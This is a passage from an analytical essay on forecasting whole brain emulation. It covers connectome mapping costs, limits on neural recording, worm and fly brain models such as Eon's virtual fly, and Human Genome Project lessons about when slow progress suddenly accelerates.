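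The Harvard-led project should be a good test because its budget has to cover both imaging and proofreading. If it maps 10 cubic millimetres for about $33 million, the cost per cubic millimetre will have fallen 30-fold since MICrONS, much faster than the historical trend. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.7 billion, still well above Schons's figure.

The $100 million figure also has less independent support than it seems. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds Wellcome's estimate to $10 billion and 15 years. In December 2024, Payne predicted that a mouse map could become 100 times cheaper within five years, which gives $100 million. Thirteen months later, Schons gave the same price and the same five-year timeline, which moved the expected completion date about a year later. Wellcome's own goal of 10 to 15 years, counted from 2023, would mean completion between 2033 and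 2038.

Mapping a human brain adds further difficulties. Schons estimates the cost at $100 billion by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by about 1,000, roughly the ratio of their neuron counts. But imaging and storage depend on volume, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data as a mouse brain. It would also need far more microscopes. Barcodes might not help at all, because neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, and few people would agree to have viruses injected throughout their brains.

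Even if Schons spent $50 billion of his human emulation budget on mapping the brain, that would be about 58 cents per neuron, less than half the price in his most optimistic estimate for the mouse.

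## Why does modelling lag behind mapping?

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later nobody has built a faithful emulation of it. Researchers can't tell from the wiring alone how strongly neurons influence each other, which chemicals alter their behaviour, or how the connections change with experience. Most of that information has to come from living animals, which are much harder to study than dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a laboratory can spend years imaging a preserved brain but can record a living one only for as long as the animal tolerates it.

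### The worm problem

The 1986 map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow directly between cells. It combines images of five animals, including a larva and a male, because of the technical limits of the time. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows yet how much those differences matter for a model.

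To simulate a neuron in detail, a modeller also needs to know how its voltage responds to incoming signals. The standard method is to cut through the worm's outer layer and press a glass electrode against one cell at a time, which is impossible while the animal is crawling. These recordings cover only a small subset of the worm's ion channels. OpenWorm, a community project that has worked on simulating the worm since 2011, fills the gaps with values from other species.

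Worm neurons also release more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between cells not connected by a synapse. Some act within seconds and others over hours. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms, the signals often flowed differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

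Recordings of the whole nervous system would help fill these gaps, but none exist. One of the largest datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, about half the worm's total, in some 60 crawling worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes and captured 1.7 images per second. Schons, in Asimov Press, gives a lower figure, putting the record for freely moving worms at under a third of their neurons. Tracking software can't follow a crawling worm when it bends into coils and loops.

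With so little data, models can predict neural activity only briefly. Simeon and colleagues, whose work the 2025 report reviews, pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 seconds. Accuracy improved steadily with more data, but if that trend continued, predicting even 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

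The most complete working model, BAAIWorm (2024), represents 136 neurons in fine detail. Its builders checked five of them against electrode recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it, as real worms do. But this is one behaviour from fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and the fitted synapses could still be wrong, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off.

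In 2023 researchers proposed doing that for every neuron in the worm. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours but published no budget. Until somebody runs those experiments, the lack of a worm emulation after 40 years is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, but much better evidence that a connectome doesn't lead to an emulation by itself.

### How fast can researchers record neurons?

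One can measure recording capacity by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of times each is measured per second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements per neuron per second.

| | Neurons | Measurements per second | Data points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Optical imaging today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
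| Needed for a whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Needed for a whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Schons describes the progress so far as a 1,000-fold increase, but by his own figures it is 20,000-fold. The remaining gap is 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human.

A 20,000-fold increase over 40 years means capacity doubled about every 2.8 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a roughly 100-fold increase since 2008, which implies a similar pace. If this pace continued, recording would reach the rate needed for a mouse in the early 2050s and for a human around 2080.

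These dates are probably too early. The figure of 20 measurements per second for a million neurons looks high, because optical methods usually run at 1 to 30 and tend to slow down as they cover more cells. If the true rate were 2 per second, past growth would have been slower and the remaining gap wider, which would delay the mouse date to the early 2070s. Most of these recordings also track calcium, which rises and falls too slowly to reveal every spike. And the trend may hit physical limits, since light penetrates only a short way into the brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

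The outlook is better for small brains. Recording a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons would require 28 million data points per second, not far above today's best rate. A worm would require only about 60,000, a rate researchers have long been able to exceed. Movement, slow sensors and short sessions still limit recording in these animals, but better engineering might solve all three. Schons's forecast of a fly or fish emulation by 2034 is therefore easier to believe than his dates for mammals, for which modellers would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure.

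### A fly brain built from its wiring

The best evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which turned the fly connectome into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage crosses a threshold.

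The model's builders assumed that every synapse has the same strength, so a connection with 20 synapses has 20 times the effect of a connection with one. Software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the images determines whether that effect is to excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. The only number the builders had to choose themselves was the strength of a single synapse. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that the builders set it to make sugar trigger the feeding response. That response alone therefore isn't an independent test of the model.

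The tests on live flies are more convincing. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light would activate one chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. They tested 106 types. The model had predicted that 11 would trigger the movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 that the model had predicted would not trigger it, four did.

That is an accuracy of 95%, but always answering "no" would have scored 87%, because most neurons have nothing to do with feeding. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment. Experiments also confirmed the model's new prediction that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would suppress feeding.

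The model's failures are just as useful. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a neuron that isn't already active has no effect. In real flies, one type of inhibitory neuron triggers feeding, probably by shutting off another inhibitory neuron, but the model didn't predict this. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off, which suggests that it works through chemistry the connectome doesn't record.

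These tests mostly concerned which neurons take part in two short reflexes, feeding and grooming. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and the model leaves out hunger, gap junctions and learning.

### Bigger simulations with less data

No one has mapped a mammal's complete connectome, so modellers of mammal brains have to estimate the wiring. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) explains how the Fudan team did this for 86 billion neurons. They took MRI scans of one of the authors and divided the brain into roughly 24,000 small blocks. The scans gave the number of neurons in each block and the chance that neurons in one block would connect to those in another, and a program drew the individual connections at random using those probabilities. MRI can't show which way a nerve fibre carries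 signals, and the team assumed that all long-distance connections excite their targets.

They then tuned the synapses until simulated blood-flow signals resembled those in the author's own scans. The average correlation was 0.93 at rest. For a test in which he rated pictures, the team fitted the activity of the visual area that receives the input, and the correlation across the whole brain was 0.53.

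A good fit to these signals reveals little about the wiring of individual neurons, because each signal comes from a block of cortex with an average of about 830,000 neurons. The team tuned the model using a version with only 200 million neurons, and found that much larger versions gave highly consistent signals. If a model with 430 times fewer neurons can match the scans about as well, a good match can't establish that the full-size model is right. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that matching blood flow is a limited test. They also left out all learning and the delays between neurons.

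In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a smaller piece of brain in much more detail. The model represents the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, as GeekWire (2025) reports. The cortex holds about a seventh of a mouse's neurons.

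The team based the model on databases of mouse cell types and of connections between regions. They simulated the cortex in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, and left out plasticity, detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, thinks the same machine could hold a model of a monkey brain with 6 billion neurons. But he told GeekWire that running a brain model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

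### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems used the 2024 fly model in the virtual fly it released in March 2026. Its engineers connected the model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that another group had built. Eon Systems describes a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust gathering on the antennae or a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
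2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and converts it into commands for the body.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

The third step is the weak point. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from its brain to its nerve cord, and Eon's engineers picked a handful of them. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering. Another sets the forward speed, a few trigger grooming, and the motor neuron from the 2024 experiments triggers eating. The engineers also set by hand how far a given amount of firing turns the body.

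The leg controllers came with NeuroMechFly and needed only slight changes. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated leg movements, according to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's fly has none of these neurons. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which the company calls "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

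Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, made one of the sharpest objections. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* recounts that he had advised the company not to announce an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. If so, the video can't show whether the brain model decided anything.

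Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, also claimed a behavioural accuracy of 91%, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). He probably took this figure from the 2024 study, where 91% of predictions about taste and grooming circuits were correct. If so, it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Andregg replied to his critics that uploading has different levels. The essay argues that by this standard almost any brain model based on real anatomy is a partial upload, including the 2024 model before Eon gave it a body. Accuracy does come in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models. But their scales cover plasticity and chemical signalling as well as wiring, and Eon's fly would score close to zero on both plasticity and chemical signalling. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study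 and now works at Eon, accepts that Eon's fly is not a "full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which a worm's wiring makes a virtual fly walk. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, rewarding it for imitating real flies. The resulting walk was highly realistic.

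Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. All the learning took place in the trained network. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic movement is no evidence of a realistic brain. They think random wiring would have worked just as well, though they didn't report testing it. Eon's set-up is different, because its engineers chose the output neurons by hand for their known roles. But Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly.

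Minnick and colleagues made that kind of comparison in October 2026. They applied the 2024 model's rules, without any training, to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. Their virtual flies walked through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour and reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18%.

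This is much stronger evidence than a video, but the wiring contributed less than one might assume from the numbers. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body in response. The network supplied a single number that determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away, and how strongly. When the team replaced the brain region that produces this number with a constant, all 20 flies found every source in a test arena. This suggests that the rule could navigate without the real wiring, which was needed only to determine that the odour was attractive.

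The same researchers tested 15 pathways whose function is known from real flies, and seven behaved correctly. Several of the failures had clear causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate its target, because in the animal the two also communicate through gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. The steering neurons DNa01 and DNa02 turned the body the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent, because in a real fly they work partly by reducing ongoing activity in the legs on one side. Eon's engineers had assigned steering to these neurons by hand, so their video could not have revealed the problem.

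### Plasticity

Researchers have arguably measured plasticity less than any other aspect of the brain. The 2024 fly model and the Fudan and Fugaku simulations all leave out learning.

Researchers have to observe a synapse before and after an experience to discover how it changes. Electron microscopy can't do this because it requires killing the animal. Recordings are too short to follow most learning. A 16-minute session covers less than a thousandth of a worm's two-week life, and in every species the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

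Another approach is to map some animals that have learned a task and others that haven't. But if up to half the connections differ between two worms, a difference between a trained worm and an untrained one may have nothing to do with the training. Researchers would need to map many trained and untrained worms to tell. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping 100 worms to find out how much their connections normally vary.

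Minnick and colleagues added a single learning rule to a simulated fly brain. Flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a region that handles smell and memory. They applied this rule to 8,377 connections, or 0.07% of the total. Before training, all 20 virtual flies approached the odour, and afterwards none did.

At first, though, the flies hadn't learned anything about the odour. A punishment signal without the odour had the same effect. In a real fly, 5% to 10% of the neurons that encode smells respond to any one odour, but in the model 68% did, and they kept firing when there was nothing to smell. The team fixed this by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. After that, the flies avoided the odour only if it had come with the punishment.

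This was a favourable case because biologists had already worked out the rule in living flies. Modellers have no comparable rule to copy for most of the brain's synapses.

Testing a learning rule in a large model would also be slow. At the speeds reported so far, simulating one day of experience would take about a month on Fugaku and two to four months on the Fudan system.

### Can researchers copy a brain they don't understand?

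Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, has argued that copying a brain without understanding it will fail. The first version of any emulation will contain mistakes, and a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for will struggle to tell a harmless difference from one that breaks the emulation, or to decide which of billions of settings to change.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap takes the opposite view, that a full inventory of parts and local rules would be enough without much understanding of the whole.

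The fly research offers some support for both. Shiu and colleagues predicted which neurons control feeding from a map and one simple rule, as one would expect from the roadmap. But Minnick and colleagues could repair their faulty smell circuit only because they knew how many neurons should respond to an odour and which kind of cell was probably at fault.

A defender of the roadmap could answer that this knowledge came from measurement. Anyone with a recording of those neurons would have seen that too many were firing, even with no theory of how flies smell. The disagreement is then about whether recordings are enough to locate the errors. They might be enough for a worm or a fly, because researchers may eventually record nearly every neuron and test the effect of switching each one off.

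For a human brain, modellers will almost certainly have recordings from only a tiny fraction of the neurons, so they will have to recognise errors in some other way, most obviously by knowing what each circuit is supposed to do. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for humans than for small animals. It is also a reason to expect later dates, because Sandberg's estimate for neuroscience would then have to include the time needed to understand much of the human brain.

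The roadmap's approach could still work if researchers learned from small animals the rules for inferring neurons' behaviour from their structure, as Schons hopes. But those rules would have to hold across species, and the worm is a poor guide to mammals because many of its neurons don't spike.

### Which milestones would be informative?

The number of neurons in a simulation should hardly affect a forecast. Fudan's model has as many neurons as a human brain, but no one can yet emulate even the worm, which has 302. Faster simulations matter little as long as missing data are the bigger obstacle.

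Videos of virtual animals are no better, unless they come with a comparison against shuffled wiring. After the male fly connectome was released in 2026, people posted clips of virtual flies playing video games and controlling robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how they worked and found that most didn't demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the clip of a fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, acknowledged that the system had learned one track and couldn't play others.

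Nobody has yet recorded at least 90% of an animal's neurons fast enough to catch single spikes, in any species, so doing this would be a real advance. Few of the worm's neurons spike, so the equivalent there would be to record nearly all of them as it crawls freely. Either recording would remove the main excuse for not having an emulation.

The next milestone is a model that predicts how an individual animal's neurons respond when researchers stimulate cells they hadn't stimulated before. It should do clearly better than the same model with shuffled wiring, and its predictions should stay accurate for minutes or hours. A model that learned a task at the same rate as the animal and retained it the next day would be even more impressive, since it would need roughly the right rules for plasticity.

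The most informative result for forecasting human brain emulation would probably come from a mouse. If researchers could predict from a map of mouse cortex how its neurons had behaved in life, without using any recordings from that animal, they would have the method that Schons's plan for the human brain depends on. Success in even one cubic millimetre should change a forecast more than a perfect emulation of a worm would.

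A failed attempt to model the worm could also be informative. Modellers have never had enough data for a fair test. If a well-funded team recorded nearly all the worm's neurons, measured how each one affects the others, and still couldn't reproduce the worm's behaviour, missing data would no longer be a good explanation. Forecasters should then move their dates for the human brain considerably later.

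## Why might progress look slow and then speed up?

Since nobody has emulated even a worm, anyone who expects a human emulation within a few decades must expect the field to speed up, or at least to look as if it has. This could happen for four reasons. The amount of work done may double at a steady rate, so that almost all of it happens in the last few years. One missing part may hold up a project whose other parts are ready. Researchers may spend years building tools before they start production. And funders may hold back large sums until they see a convincing demonstration.

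### Steady doubling

The largest piece of mammal brain that anyone has mapped is one cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million. If the volume that researchers can map keeps doubling, the number of doublings still needed is:

doublings = log₂(volume of the brain / volume mapped so far)

This gives about nine doublings for the mouse and twenty for the human. With a doubling every two years, the mouse map would take about 18 years and the human map about 40.

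| Years from now | Volume mapped (mm³) | Share of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00008% |
| 10 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.09% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 38 | 524,288 | 44% |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 87% |

After 20 years, researchers would have mapped the equivalent of two mouse brains. If the growth rate stayed the same, they would finish the human map 20 years later, mapping about half of it in the last two years. Someone who assumed at the 20-year mark that they would go on mapping the same volume each year would expect the human map to take another 23,000 years.

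The doubling time matters much more than the size of the goal. Mapping the human brain would take less than seven years longer if it were ten times larger, but 20 years longer if each doubling took three years instead of two. The two-year doubling time is only an illustration and may be too fast, since the cost of mapping a neuron has historically halved about every five years. At that pace, on a constant budget, the mouse map would be 46 years away and the human map more than a century away.

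The starting point also depends on what counts as mapped. By January 2025, proofreaders had cleaned up the axons of only about 1,700 of the roughly 120,000 neurons in the mapped cubic millimetre. Counting only those neurons would put the starting point about six doublings further back, which adds 12 years at the pace in the table.

Repeated doubling is a reasonable model of progress in brain mapping because maps have a natural unit of measurement and a known full size. The same is true of recording neural activity, although physical limits may stop its growth before it covers a mammal's brain. Modelling the brain has no natural unit or known size, and mapping half a connectome does not mean an emulation is half finished.

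### Underestimating exponential growth

Most people are bad at extrapolating growth of this kind. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The answer is more than 20,000. In experiments like this, it was common for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They noticed that the growth was speeding up but greatly underestimated how much. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and people who dealt with growth processes every day did no better.

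Later studies also found that people misjudge exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers reported that seeing more of the series didn't improve people's answers. Levy and Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. During the Covid pandemic, Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they were told the doubling time of infections rather than the daily growth rate.

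A forecaster who judges progress in brain mapping by the share completed will therefore tend to give dates that are too late. Some of the surveyed neuroscientists might have made this mistake, but the survey didn't test for it. They may also have been thinking mainly about modelling, where there is no steady doubling to underestimate.

People can avoid this bias by doing the arithmetic instead of relying on intuition. Kurzweil did the arithmetic, but his predicted dates for brain models were still much too early.

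### Waiting for the last part

Steady doubling produces a series of larger and larger maps, but a project held up by one missing part may have much less to show. In the scenario worked out by hand earlier, neuroscience was ready in 2055, 11 years after everything else. The number of working human emulations would have gone from zero in 2054 to one in 2055.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, Sandberg expects working emulations of smaller animals to give plenty of warning. The Asimov Press essay's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Running even a very simple model of a mouse brain takes about 20 graphics processors, and a human one about 20,000. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, a project with a fixed budget could run the human model about 17 years after the mouse model. Spending 30 times as much on the human model would cut the wait to less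 than nine years.

If neuroscience is last, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after a long period without visible progress had convinced society that the field wasn't worth watching. The worm partly fits this description. If someone collected the missing recordings, researchers might go from having no worm emulation to having a good one within a few years.

A surprise emulation of a human brain is harder to imagine, because someone would have to scan the brain before anyone knew how to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg's formula allows this, but it is hard to see who would pay anything like Schons's $100 billion for a map they couldn't use. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will need validated emulations of small animals to justify large investments in mammals. If so, a breakthrough would first produce a working emulation of a worm, fly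 or fish, and there would be years of warning while researchers raised money and scanned a human brain.

That warning could be short if mapping had become very cheap by then, or if researchers had already mapped human brains for medical reasons. People could also miss it, because after decades of failed promises and misleading videos, many might dismiss the first accurate fly emulation as another false alarm.

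### The Human Genome Project

The usual example of a slow project that sped up is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA within 15 years. Kurzweil helped popularize the story. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage from his book describing biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and thought the rest would take a century or more. In his talks, Kurzweil has added that the project was only 1% complete after seven and a half years, and that seven more doublings finished it. In another version, it was only 2% complete after ten years.

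We can check these claims against published totals. JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported that in November 1997 databases held about 80 million bases of human sequence in stretches of at least 10,000 bases, or 2.7% of the genome. Half of it had been added in the previous six months, so the share in May must have been about 1.3%. The table below gives the later totals.

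| Date | Finished | Finished or in draft |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 1.3% | – |
| November 1997 | 2.7% | – |
| October 1998 | 6% | – |
| Early 1999 | 9% | About 15% |
| June 2000 | 24% | 87% |
| November 2001 | 55% | 97% |
| April 2003 | About 98% of the part containing genes | – |

The 15-year plan reached its midpoint in the spring of 1998, as Human Genome News' *New Five-Year Plan in Process as HGP Passes Midpoint* (1998) reported that July. By then roughly 4% of the genome was finished, not 1%. But the project ended early, after about twelve and a half years, so its actual midpoint was around the start of 1997, when the share was about 1%. The version with 2% after ten years is wrong, because by the autumn of 2000 about a quarter of the genome was finished and most of the rest was in draft.

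Kurzweil's figure of one doubling a year is also about right on average, since going from one ten-thousandth of the genome to all of it takes 13.3 doublings. But the finished share doubled about every ten months between November 1997 and June 2000, while the last doubling took about a year and a half because closing the remaining gaps and correcting errors was slow. A brain map could also slow down near the end, in which case it would be half done more than one doubling time before completion.

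The sceptics in Kurzweil's story were less naive than he implies. At a rate of one ten-thousandth of the genome a year, sequencing would have taken 10,000 years. Anyone who expected it to take a century was assuming an average pace a hundred times faster. Like the participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, they allowed for some acceleration but not nearly enough.

### Tools before production

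The low total in 1997 was also part of the plan. According to JASON, the project aimed to complete 80 million bases by September 1998 and reached that number about ten months early. The project was ahead of schedule even though 97% of the genome was still missing.

The Human Genome Project spent its early years mapping chromosomes in detail, improving methods for handling DNA and sequencing smaller genomes. Collins, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes these as necessary steps towards the human sequence in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). The budget for the NIH's sequencing centres rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Their share of the NIH's genome money rose from about 14% to 57% over the same period, based on the totals in the U.S.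 Department of Energy's *Budget*.

Collins recalls that when the Human Genome Project's international partners met in 1996, output was too low, costs were too high and the technology was immature. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos write in *The Human Genome Project* that by February 1999 the essentials of every advance they needed were in place, including more automation, better sequencing machines, and software for reading and assembling the DNA fragments. Yet less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced, even counting rough drafts.

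That month, at a meeting in Houston, Collins proposed finishing at least a draft of 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of the existing goal. Some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, although in their experience attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year had almost always failed. The new machines worked poorly at first, and by September the centres were well behind. By January 2000 they were together reading 1,000 bases a second, and in June they announced the draft.

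Part of this surge came from lowering the standard, because a draft could have gaps and more errors. At the time of the London announcement, the project had covered 97% of the genome, sequenced 87% of it and finished only 24% to its own standard of accuracy, according to Walgate's *Public or private?*. Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* reported in November 2001 that the finished share had reached 55%, and the project later finished the rest.

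Brain mappers must similarly choose whether to announce a map once software has traced it or wait until it has been proofread. A sudden jump in the volume mapped would be less impressive if the new maps had not been proofread. Mistakes in a draft connectome could also harm a model more than gaps in a draft genome harmed the search for genes, because a single false merger can connect two neurons that never communicate.

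Brain mapping, like genome sequencing, involves repeating the same few steps an enormous number of times, and automation can speed up most of them. Several laboratories are now building tools to map whole mouse brains, so the small volume mapped so far is weak evidence that mapping will stay slow. Researchers have mapped 0.2% of the mouse brain, a larger share than the 0.01% of the human genome that had been sequenced in 1990. The share of the human brain mapped so far is about 120 times smaller than that 1990 genome share.

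The comparison is much weaker for modelling. The genome project started with a chemical method that worked and finished with an improved version of it. JASON looked at several newer methods in 1997 and found none of them ready for large-scale use. Nobody has even a slow, expensive method for turning a brain map into an accurate model.

JASON also warned that once the sequence was finished, researchers would still have to work out where the genes were and what they did, largely from other experiments. The genome project could succeed without that knowledge because it had promised only a sequence, whereas an emulation project has to produce something that works.

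### Money after a demonstration

Cheaper sequencing accounts for only about half of the genome project's growth in output. The price at the best laboratories fell nearly sixfold, from about 50 cents a base in late 1997 to less than 9 cents in November 2002. Over the same period, the NIH's budget for sequencing centres rose nearly fivefold, from about $43 million to $199 million, though some of that money paid for sequencing other species.

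Much of the extra money followed successful pilot projects. *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, a 1999 press release from NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, reports that over three years eight teams finished 260 million bases to the required accuracy and cut the average price to between 20 and 30 cents per base. The institute then awarded $81.6 million to three of the largest teams, and the Wellcome Trust made about $77 million available to a fourth, the Sanger Centre in Britain.

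Competition may have helped too. In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome on its own. Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, reports that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the public project's largest centres, attributed the acceleration to better machines and to Celera. Collins accepts that the rivalry was an added incentive but denies that the public project needed it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the pilots began two years before Celera's announcement, which supports him.

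Schons expects something similar to happen with emulation, with each larger budget depending on success at the previous stage. Going from $100 million for a fly or fish to, say, $30 billion for a human would add as much capacity as eight doublings of what a dollar can buy, or 16 years of technical progress at one doubling every two years. Funders can make this increase only once, though, and any further growth then has to come mainly from better methods.

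Money also helps less when researchers still lack a key idea. Sequencing centres could spend their grants on more machines and staff because they knew how to use them. The Human Brain Project got its funding without first showing that its approach worked on even a small brain.

The genome project also had the advantage of early long-term funding. In 1988, when the best-equipped laboratories could read only about 1,000 bases a day, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years. The project already existed when the pilots determined who would get the money for full-scale sequencing. Emulation has no such commitment, so its supporters still have to persuade somebody to pay for the first demonstration.

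Sequencing also required a much smaller price drop. Its price fell less than sixfold between 1997 and 2002, while a $1 billion mouse connectome would require the price per neuron to fall at least a hundredfold. A successful fly emulation might persuade a government to fund a mouse project, but it wouldn't make mouse neurons easier to trace.

Early budgets may also be too low. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the first estimate for the human genome, in the mid-1980s, was about $100 million, but by 1988, after several more workshops, it had risen to $3–6 billion. Schons's budgets for emulation could rise similarly once engineers plan each step, and funders who were ready to pay $1 billion might not pay $30 billion.

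### Slow or stalled?

The main objection to all four arguments is that a stalled field would also progress slowly. The lack of an emulation today is about equally likely whether the field is stalled or nearing a surge, so forecasters can't use it to tell which is true. An enthusiast could also use these arguments to excuse a delay of any length.

The choice of examples makes this worse. People cite the Human Genome Project because it succeeded. The Human Brain Project was also far from its goal at its midpoint, with no simulated human brain, but its progress didn't surge afterward. People have no reason to cite it as a lesson about exponential growth, so anyone who reasons from famous cases will hear mostly about projects that sped up.

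In 1997 an observer could have seen that the genome project was not stalled by looking beyond the share completed. The total sequenced had doubled in six months, and the price per base was known. JASON calculated that a capacity of 50 million bases a year would have to double every 18 months for the project to finish by 2005. Worldwide capacity was already about 100 million bases a year, and by November 2002 the project's own capacity had passed 1,400 million, which implies a doubling about every 16 months. The leading laboratories therefore had some basis for their confidence. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence*, a 1998 article from two of them, reported 98 million finished bases and excellent prospects of completing the rest by 2005.

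Forecasters could follow similar measures for emulation:

- **Cost and labour per neuron.** They should compare maps of the same species, proofread to the same standard. If automation works as well as its developers hope, the next fly or fish should take far less than the half-hour of proofreading per neuron that recent ones needed.
- **Volume of mammal brain proofread.** If the volume doubles every two years from the cubic millimetre published in 2025, it should reach 10 cubic millimetres in about 2032. Two teams hope to map that much by around 2028. If nobody has done it by the mid-2030s, the case for a surge in mapping will look weak.
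- **Recording capacity.** Besides the data rate, forecasters should track the share of the brain covered, the length of sessions and whether the animal can move freely, because a higher rate can hide a lack of progress on all three.
- **Animals with both kinds of data.** Very few animals have had their neurons recorded and then mapped. Modellers need many more of these paired datasets to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity.
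- **Accuracy of predictions.** In March 2025 the zebrafish team released ZAPBench, a test in which models predict the future activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva. If models given the fish's wiring predicted steadily further ahead, and did better than models without it, that would be the closest thing modelling has to a falling price per base.

These measures can't rule out a sudden discovery, since an important idea might not affect any of them until it worked. They could still show that a forecast of steady improvement was wrong. For example, a forecaster who expects mapping costs to fall tenfold in five years should move the predicted arrival date later if costs fall only twofold.

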